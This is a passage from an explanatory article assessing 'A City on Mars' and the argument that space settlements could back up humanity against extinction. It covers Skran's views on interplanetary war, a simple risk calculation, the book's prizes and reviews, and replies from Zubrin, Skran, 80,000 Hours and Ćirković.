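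Skran argues that gas would achieve little because settlers would have breathing masks and air filters in case of fires and industrial leaks, and that quarantine and separate sections would slow a biological attack. He argues that countries refrain from using nuclear weapons mainly because they fear retaliation, and that this fear would be just as great in space. A nuclear explosion in a vacuum has no blast wave, and no wind carries the fallout. He adds that many settlements would be deep underground to shield them from space radiation, and that this would also protect them from bombs.

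Skran's main argument is that an attack across the solar system would take weeks, months or years, which leaves time to escape, prepare a defence or strike back, whereas missiles could devastate Earth in half an hour. He also suggests a "dead hand", an automatic weapon far from the Sun that would fire if it lost contact with its home settlement. This might deter an attacker, but it could also start a war if a transmitter broke.

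Distance would protect thousands of scattered settlements much better than one city on Mars. Skran admits that an enemy could destroy a couple of settlements, and he bases his argument on a fully settled solar system. The space-backup argument usually concerns the first city or two. Until there were many more settlements, humanity would have a new possible cause of war and only a small part of the protection that Skran describes.

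### Weighing protection against danger

A simple sum, which comes from neither side, illustrates what a settlement would have to achieve. Let *r* be the yearly risk of extinction without a settlement, *f* the share of those catastrophes that the settlement would survive, and *a* the yearly risk of extinction that settling space adds. The settlement lowers the total risk only if:

*f* × *r* > *a*

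If Skran's supposed risk of 1 in 1,000 per year is right and a settlement would survive a fifth of the catastrophes, it removes a risk of 2 in 10,000 per year. To lower the total risk, it must add less than that. If refuges on Earth would already save humanity in three-quarters of the cases the settlement would survive, the settlement removes only a quarter as much risk, and the limit falls to 5 in 100,000 per year.

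Timing makes the test harder, because a settlement protects nobody until it can survive without Earth, and the dangers from heavy objects and rivalries could come earlier. If building such a settlement took 200 years and added an extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 per year, the added risk would total about 2 per cent. If the settlement then removed a risk of 2 in 10,000 per year while still adding 1 in 10,000, it would take roughly another 200 years to offset that 2 per cent.

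Sandberg is more hopeful. He estimates that if the yearly risk stays the same, a settled Mars would at least halve the total risk to humanity, leaving aside dangers that threaten both planets. This estimate is cautious for the years just after the settlement becomes independent, since two separate disasters would rarely strike close together. Over a longer period, it depends on whether the survivors resettle the lost planet. If each planet had an independent risk of 1 in 1,000 per year and nobody resettled a lost one, humanity would last 1,500 years on average instead of 1,000, because the first planet would be lost after about 500 years and the other would last about 1,000 more. For lasting protection, the survivors would have to be able to return to Earth and rebuild.

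Nobody can measure any of the three terms well. Humanity's long survival limits how high natural risks could be, but it is little help in estimating the risks from new weapons or AI. The share of these risks that a settlement would survive could be high if pandemics are the main threat and close to zero if AI is. The added risk depends on the politics of societies that don't exist yet. Weinersmith's claim to Lux Capital, that it is "not at all obvious" that a second planet reduces the risk, is therefore easy to defend. The Weinersmiths make a stronger claim in the book's conclusion, that settling the solar system "will likely increase the danger". Supporting that claim would require some idea of how large the added risk is.

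### The survival cathedral and the hot tub

The book's conclusion calls the long project of securing humanity in space a "survival cathedral". Skran quotes three conditions, any one of which would be enough for the authors to build it. They would do so if war and terrorism had been absent for ages, if a force field let people control what falls through the atmosphere, or if people could settle around a star so distant that war with the settlement was all but impossible. Each condition would reduce the danger that settlement adds.

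The Weinersmiths compare settling space to buying a nuclear weapon, which even libertarians would not want their neighbours to do, because it puts everyone else at risk. They are responding to people who think settling space is a private choice, like buying a hot tub.

Skran thinks the conditions amount to ruling out settlement. He says that *A City on Mars* offers no plan for ending war, that the force field is fantasy, and that people who could settle another star would already have their cathedral. He calls waiting for war and terrorism to end close to a "suicide pact", because other disasters could strike first. He finds the nuclear comparison far-fetched because the wars Deudney fears are centuries away, while the benefits of working near Earth would come sooner. If settlement proved too dangerous, he says, people could stop after developing the Moon and the nearest asteroids. That would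 avoid a war with Mars, but the heavy objects would still be close to Earth.

Zach Weinersmith set a less demanding standard when he spoke to Lux Capital. He asked for a world where war and terrorism are "either unthinkable or much less likely", and pointed out that war between France and Germany, once regular, is now almost unthinkable. By that standard, the wait might be long but would not have to last forever.

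The conditions are still hard to reconcile with the first chapter, which finds "a decent case" for a reserve off Earth and objects mainly to the hurry. A reader of that chapter would expect better technology to be enough eventually, but the conclusion also requires peace, a shield or a distant star.

The two passages can be reconciled only over a very long period. Without war, people would have one less major reason to want a backup. If they had also learned to control their other dangerous technologies, the remaining risk would be natural, perhaps one in a million per year by Sandberg's estimate. That adds up to about 10 per cent over 100,000 years, which is a decent case for building a backup at some point but no reason to rush. Skran's objection is about the years before then, when the weapons still exist and everyone lives on one planet.

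## How the book was received

*A City on Mars* sold well and won two major prizes, and most general reviewers accepted its case against settling space soon as a backup for humanity. Space advocates were more critical, but the two who replied most prominently, Robert Zubrin and Dale Skran, did not defend the version of the backup argument that the book criticizes.

### Sales and prizes

Penguin Press published the book in the United States on 7 November 2023 and describes it as an instant New York Times bestseller. The Bestseller Observatory's *Hardcover Nonfiction* (2023), an unofficial archive that appears to reproduce the newspaper's list, shows it entering at number 11 in the week of 26 November.

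*A City on Mars* won the Hugo Award for Best Related Work on 11 August 2024 (Glasgow 2024, *2024 Hugo Award Winners*, 2024). Members of the World Science Fiction Convention vote for the Hugos, so the award came from science-fiction fans, who have more reason than most to hope that the book is wrong.

The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, gave *A City on Mars* the Trivedi Science Book Prize, worth £25,000, on 24 October 2024. In the society's *A City on Mars announced as winner* (2024), John Hutchinson, the biologist who chaired the judges, said that a city on Mars might be centuries away but that "many good reasons remain" to pursue settlement. The judges praised the book's research, humour and accessible writing. Their praise is evidence of good scholarship, but they were judging a work of popular science, not whether a settlement would lower the risk of extinction.

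### General reviewers

In *What would life on Mars actually look like?*, a review for The Spectator, James Ball (2023) asked whether living off Earth was "the ultimate insurance policy for our species" and gave the book's answer as "don't pin your hopes on it". He wrote that a lasting settlement would need 100 million to a billion people. That is only the top of the range the Weinersmiths collected, which starts at 100,000, so his summary makes settlement look harder than the book does. He did tell readers that settlement could happen eventually, if people first kept Earth going for long enough.

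Tom Ireland concluded in The Biologist that settlements would not be ready on a large enough scale or soon enough to save people from trouble on Earth. He found the book "heartbreaking" because many of the world's richest people seemed keener on leaving the planet than on keeping it liveable. In The Common Reader, Ben Fulton accepted the case against space as a rescue but complained that the book often ignores the useful inventions that large scientific projects produce by accident. Such inventions may be a reason to fund space research, but they do not make a settlement a better backup, and the Weinersmiths' own research programme might produce some too.

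In *Book Review*, the technology writer Terence Eden (2026) joked that the book must be a plot to demoralise "a generation of starry-eyed dreamers", but admitted that he could find no fault with its logic. He agreed that any technology good enough for space would be more useful on Earth. He gave the book four and a half stars, though he wished that the authors had "come to a different conclusion".

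Reviewers disagreed about how gloomy the book is. In reviews the publisher selected, Stephen Bush of the Financial Times wrote that anyone wanting a settlement soon would have to be "wildly optimistic or crushingly stupid", while Gifford Wong, in Science, found "a confident belief that humanity will one day travel off-planet". Both are fair, since Bush was writing about the near future and Wong about the distant future. Reason's *Should Humans Settle Mars?* called the thesis a "buzzkill" but accurately said that the book's answers to the three questions in its subtitle are roughly "not any time soon", "maybe/maybe not" and "definitely no".

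The book may also date quickly because the space industry is changing fast. In a review for The Orkney News, Lunan (2026) pointed out that the Weinersmiths wrote before Starship's successful eleventh test flight. But they had already accepted that rockets were improving quickly, and a better rocket does not show whether children can grow up healthy on Mars.

### Zubrin's charge of contradiction

Zubrin was much less friendly. In Quillette he called the book's central thesis "inherently contradictory" because the Weinersmiths treat settling space as pointless and impossible but also want laws to stop countries from fighting over it. He complained that they never explain why anyone would race to the Moon if mining it does not pay.

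They do offer prestige as an explanation. The Common Reader quotes them as writing that sending people into space has little practical use for its price, but shows off a country's "wealth, organization, and technical competence". Zach Weinersmith made the same point at more length when the 80,000 Hours interviewer asked a similar question. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957, the leaders of both superpowers were surprised by how much people cared. According to Weinersmith, surveys across Europe then found double-digit shifts towards seeing the Soviet Union as the leading technological power, although the United States was well ahead in microelectronics. He told Lux Capital that countries might fight over an economically worthless Moon because "it has salience to people".

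This answers the charge of contradiction, since land that is worthless to a mining company can still matter to a government. The book doesn't call settlement impossible, either. But prestige is a better explanation for rivalry than for war. The superpowers raced to the Moon in the 1960s without fighting over it, and Weinersmith told 80,000 Hours that he does not expect a dispute there to start a third world war. He does worry about tension between nuclear powers. That tension is a good reason to improve space law, but it adds only a little to the case that settlement could cause extinction.

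Zubrin also argues that the law already prevents such disputes. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, 114 countries have given up any claim to territory on other worlds, so he thinks a war over land is far more likely on Earth. Weinersmith worries that the treaty bans claims to territory but, as the United States reads it, lets countries take resources. The best sites on the Moon, with near-constant sunlight beside craters that hold ice, are very small. The Artemis Accords, an American-led agreement on conduct in space, allow a country to declare a "safety zone" around its base and ask others not to land there. A single zone might cover much of the best ground without anyone formally owning it.

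Zubrin himself gives governments a reason to compete in space. He argues that mastering it would give free countries a great military advantage, and cites Ukraine's use of satellites against Russia. His examples are in orbit, not on the Moon, but a rival government that agreed with him would also try to master space.

Still, Zubrin agrees with the Weinersmiths about one form of the backup argument. He is glad to see them ridicule "silly and/or morally repugnant" reasons for going to space, including the idea that some people could survive there "after we destroy the Earth and kill off the rest". He may object only to that callous version. *We the Living* (Ćirković, 2026) lists a 2019 work by Zubrin among those that argue for settling space to help humanity survive.

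In Quillette, Zubrin bases his case for settling Mars on invention. He argues that settlers short of farmland and workers would have to develop biotechnology, robots and nuclear power, just as frontier America produced the steamboat and the light bulb. Weinersmith told Lux Capital that historians no longer take seriously the theory that the frontier formed the American character, and that most good technology does not come from the harshest parts of Earth. Even if Zubrin is right, this reason for settling Mars is unrelated to surviving the loss of Earth.

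### Skran's charge of a straw man

Skran calls the idea of a near-term backup for humanity a "straw man". He knows of nobody "beyond Elon Musk" who seriously proposes one, and he thinks even Musk almost certainly doesn't believe his own numbers and simply wants to go as fast as possible.

Musk is a major exception. He controls the company that is trying to build the settlement, and he has repeatedly promised one within decades. When he put the Moon ahead of Mars in February 2026, he defended the switch as the faster way to secure civilisation. Universe Today's *SpaceX Makes a Huge Pivot, Wants to Build on the Moon Instead* reported that he had called the Moon "a distraction" about a year earlier. By changing destination to save ten years, he is arguing for a near-term backup, whether or not he believes his own dates. The Weinersmiths were right to tell readers not to believe those dates,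 even if he doesn't believe them himself.

Musk is not quite alone in wanting to hurry. Ćirković cites a 2019 article in the journal Futures by B. P. Green, who argues in its title that self-preservation makes "rapid space settlement" necessary. Skran's charge is fairer when applied to organised advocates such as his own National Space Society, which works on a timescale of centuries. The book could have made that difference clearer, but it could hardly have left out Musk, the most powerful advocate of all.

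Skran also concedes most of what the Weinersmiths say about timing in their first chapter and, like them, does not expect settlements to offer much protection this century. He allows ten years to build a self-sustaining economy in low Earth orbit and another fifty to extend it to the Moon. After that, people would build the first free-floating settlements, which would still depend on supplies from Earth. He accepts that work on a truly independent settlement may not start for 100 years. A self-sustaining civilisation across the inner solar system would follow hundreds of years later, and "only then will our chances of species survival materially improve".

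Skran (2024) was warmer in *No City on Mars?*, a shorter review for the society's magazine. He wrote that the Weinersmiths "have done us a favor" by finding holes in the advocates' arguments, and that he was more disappointed in his own side for leaving them open. He thought the biology chapters were the best, which fits his support for the book's proposed research on gravity and reproduction. He recommended the book to people who already know the subject, but not as an introduction.

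His main scientific complaint was that the book spends too long on the harm done by weightlessness, when no serious advocate wants a weightless settlement. This is a good defence of the rotating stations he prefers, but a weaker one of a city on the Moon or Mars, where settlers would live in partial gravity. The Weinersmiths had almost no evidence about partial gravity that they could have used in place of the research on weightlessness.

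Skran objected even more strongly to the book's ideas about law. He thinks that handing control of space to a United Nations agency, as the little-used Moon Agreement of 1979 envisages, would end development beyond Earth orbit. If he is right, the legal part of wait-and-go-big could prevent space settlement permanently instead of delaying it.

### People who work on existential risk

Many people in the 80,000 Hours audience want to reduce existential risk, so they already accept that a catastrophe could end humanity. Luisa Rodriguez, the host who interviewed Zach Weinersmith in 2024, told him that once she had read his counterarguments, the backup argument "completely falls apart" (80,000 Hours). She reasoned that Mars is worse than Earth in every way, and that technology able to make Mars pleasant could more easily fix problems on Earth. This is a good answer to the case for settling Mars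 because of climate change, but it does not cover a disaster that kills everyone on Earth.

She then objected that if AI systems became as capable as human scientists, companies could run millions of them and set a small fraction to work on settling space. She accepted that children and trees would still take years to grow, but thought that many of the other problems might be solved much sooner than the book assumes.

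A year later, in July 2025, 80,000 Hours reused the exchange in a compilation about recovering from global catastrophes and put her proviso in the heading. According to the heading, settling space would not help "anytime soon (unless AI gets crazy good)". Weinersmith had conceded less, since he doubted that even much better technology would make settling space a way to reduce the risk. Most of the compilation is about surviving and rebuilding on Earth, with advice on feeding everyone after a disaster and recovering lost knowledge.

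One host's change of mind is weak evidence of what a whole field thinks. Anders Sandberg, who studies the same risks, is more hopeful about a settled Mars.

Rodriguez also wanted settlements because, over hundreds of years, they could let many more people live good lives. Weinersmith found this "quite compelling", but asked whether settling space soon would make that future more likely or less. For people who care about the number of future lives, extinction is an enormous loss, so even a small added risk of it could outweigh the benefit of starting a century earlier.

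### "Which humanity?"

In his paper in the Journal of the British Interplanetary Society, Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, defends advocates of settlement who say "we" when they mean the whole species. Some critics object and ask "which humanity" a colony would save, or for whom it would be a refuge. Ćirković replies that nobody asks such things about a lifeboat. He compares the critics' question with asking which humanity an existential catastrophe would destroy. The answer to that is obviously all of it, and he argues that the two questions are so nearly symmetrical that the critics' question must be just as trivial.

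The symmetry holds for the species but not for individual people, because a catastrophe could kill everyone on Earth, while a settlement would save only the settlers. Ćirković compares settlement to the eradication of smallpox, which benefited humanity as a whole, but eradication protected people wherever they lived. His better reply is that an advanced colony might help survivors on Earth rebuild after a collapse, though the colony would first have to survive without supplies from Earth.

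Little of this applies to the Weinersmiths, who also care about the survival of the species. Ćirković mentions their book mainly to point out that its subtitle uses "we" three times, and he complains about science prizes for books that attack space advocates. He says people should ask whether a refuge works before they argue about who gets into it. *A City on Mars* takes the questions in that order and concludes that the refuge will not work for a very long time.

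Ćirković also criticizes Adam Becker, whose *More Everything Forever* (2025) attacks Silicon Valley's plans for AI and space. He quotes Becker's conclusion as "We aren't leaving Earth", which goes further than the Weinersmiths do. Becker also quotes the astronomer Lucianne Walkowicz, who asks who would be included in a backup of humanity, a question about fairness that would remain even if every technical problem were solved.

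Skran is encouraged by the growing number of critics. He cites the saying that opponents first ignore a movement, then laugh at it, then fight it, and then lose. But plenty of movements have faced opposition and then failed.

### Since the turn to the Moon

Musk has made no known public reply to the book, and the Weinersmiths do not seem to have commented on SpaceX's switch to the Moon. In July 2026, one of them apparently answered Eden's review in an unsigned Bluesky reply, which appears under Eden's post. The writer thanked him for separating his feelings from his reasoning and said that "our book is completely consistent with a Star Trek future".

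The astrophysicist Martin Elvis, whom Zach Weinersmith describes as a reviewer of the book, argues in *No cities on the moon* (2026) that the Moon has too little water for cities and that even a small one would run out after about a decade. He is more hopeful than the Weinersmiths about mining asteroids. If he is right about the water, a Moon city could survive the loss of Earth only if it could bring in water from elsewhere without Earth's help.
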